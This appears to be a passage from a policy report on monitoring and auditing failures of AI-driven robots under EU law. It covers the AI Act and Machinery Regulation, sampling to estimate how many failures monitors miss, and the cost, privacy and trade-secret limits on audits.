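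Providers must still write a monitoring plan, but the European Commission no longer has to prescribe its contents. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, guidance with a template will replace the binding template by 2 September 2027. According to the regulation, this gives providers more freedom to adapt monitoring to their organisation. That could help a robot maker whose failures need physical inspection, but it also makes it easier to submit a telemetry-only plan. The template could address this by including a question about how the provider estimates how many failures its monitoring misses.

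Article 72 does not apply directly to most factory and warehouse robots, because they count as machinery, which the new regulation moves to a part of Annex I that the article does not cover. Instead, the Commission must add AI requirements that reflect Article 72 to the EU's separate Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission has yet to adopt these rules, which will determine how much monitoring robot makers have to do. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a briefing from a French workplace-risk body, adds that harmonised standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation are not yet available, although the regulation's basic safety requirements remain in force.

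These rules also focus on harm to people and property. The European Union states that AI used only for quality control unrelated to safety does not perform a safety function. A monitor that stops an arm near a worker may therefore fall under the new requirements, while one that only checks whether a bag lies flat in its box probably will not. The operator and its customers would then have to deal with the bag monitor's false successes themselves. US crash reporting similarly leaves out failures that cause no crash.

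### Access for independent auditors

An operator that audits its own monitor has reasons to prefer a flattering result, and it can get one by raising the threshold to report fewer alarms or by assigning its most careful worker to the episodes under review. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) proposes that companies using robots on a large scale report regularly, with telemetry that outsiders can audit and verification by third parties. This is partly because companies may manipulate the figures they report.

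Liu is mainly concerned with effects on work. The proposed reports would identify the robot's software version, supplier, site, tasks and operating hours, as well as changes in the workforce. An auditor could use them to calculate failures per hour or compare versions, but would also need a random sample of episodes without alarms to estimate recall. To prevent the operator from influencing the sample, the auditor should draw it from a complete list of episodes that the operator hands over after the work is done.

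The logs must be detailed enough to reconstruct what happened. In Qin and colleagues' proposed test suite, a complete record shows who requested an action, who carried it out, which rule the system checked and whether a person intervened. For an audit of misses, the record should also include the monitor's version, score and threshold at the time. Otherwise, an auditor can't tell whether the monitor missed a failure because the score was low or because the threshold was too high.

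EU law lets the AI Office appoint independent auditors and order companies to keep data, but these powers hardly apply to robots. They apply to certain systems based on general-purpose AI models and to AI in very large online platforms. Among the systems based on general-purpose models, the regulation excludes those in products listed in Annex I, which include machinery.

### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

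If a review takes two minutes, auditing 300 episodes takes 10 hours. Checking the hypothetical fleet's 630 alarms already takes 21 hours a day, so a daily audit would increase the work by almost half. An operator could instead spread the 300 reviews over a week and still get a bound of about 1% for that week. The sample size also hardly depends on the size of the fleet. With the same failure and alarm rates, finding no failures in 300 reviews would establish a recall of at least 60% whether the fleet ran 10,000 episodes or a million.

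Small operators would therefore have to examine a much larger share of their episodes. Liu suggests scaling the requirements to the number of robots, the sector and the risk, so that regulators do not treat a small trial like a large deployment. Small operators with the same robot and software could also pool their reviews, though a pooled estimate could hide a problem at one site.

Privacy is harder to reconcile with auditing. A robot's cameras may film workers or, in a home, a family, and even data from its joints can reveal how fast a person works beside it. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* applies the principle of data minimisation to telemetry and logs, so an operator should collect and keep only the data it needs. But if the operator does this by deleting every recording without an alarm, it also deletes the evidence of every failure the monitors missed.

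One compromise is to keep a random sample of the recordings when the rest are deleted, blur the faces in it, and delete the sample after the review. Some tasks can be audited without recording people. For example, an auditor can open a box to see whether the cable is in the right place. In a home, it may be impossible to check the result without seeing people's private lives, so an audit might have to rely on volunteers, whose homes may not be typical.

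Companies also have legitimate reasons to keep detailed logs secret, since the logs can reveal production speed, customers and the behaviour of an expensive model. Liu proposes protecting this data with access controls and aggregated figures. An auditor could examine the logs at the company's premises and publish only the software version and the numbers of episodes, alarms, reviews and failures found. These counts are enough to calculate a bound on recall. Waymo's redacted reply to NHTSA did not include such counts.

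O’Shei (2026), in *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs*, reports that RoboColosseum, a project with Hugging Face, plans to offer 10,000 hours of evaluation on more than 100 robots and publish every run, including failures. The report relies on a social-media announcement, and the plan covers test runs, where there are no customers to protect. The published runs could still help auditors compare monitors on failures that developers did not select. To measure how often a monitor misses failures in a particular warehouse, an auditor would still need access to that warehouse's episodes.
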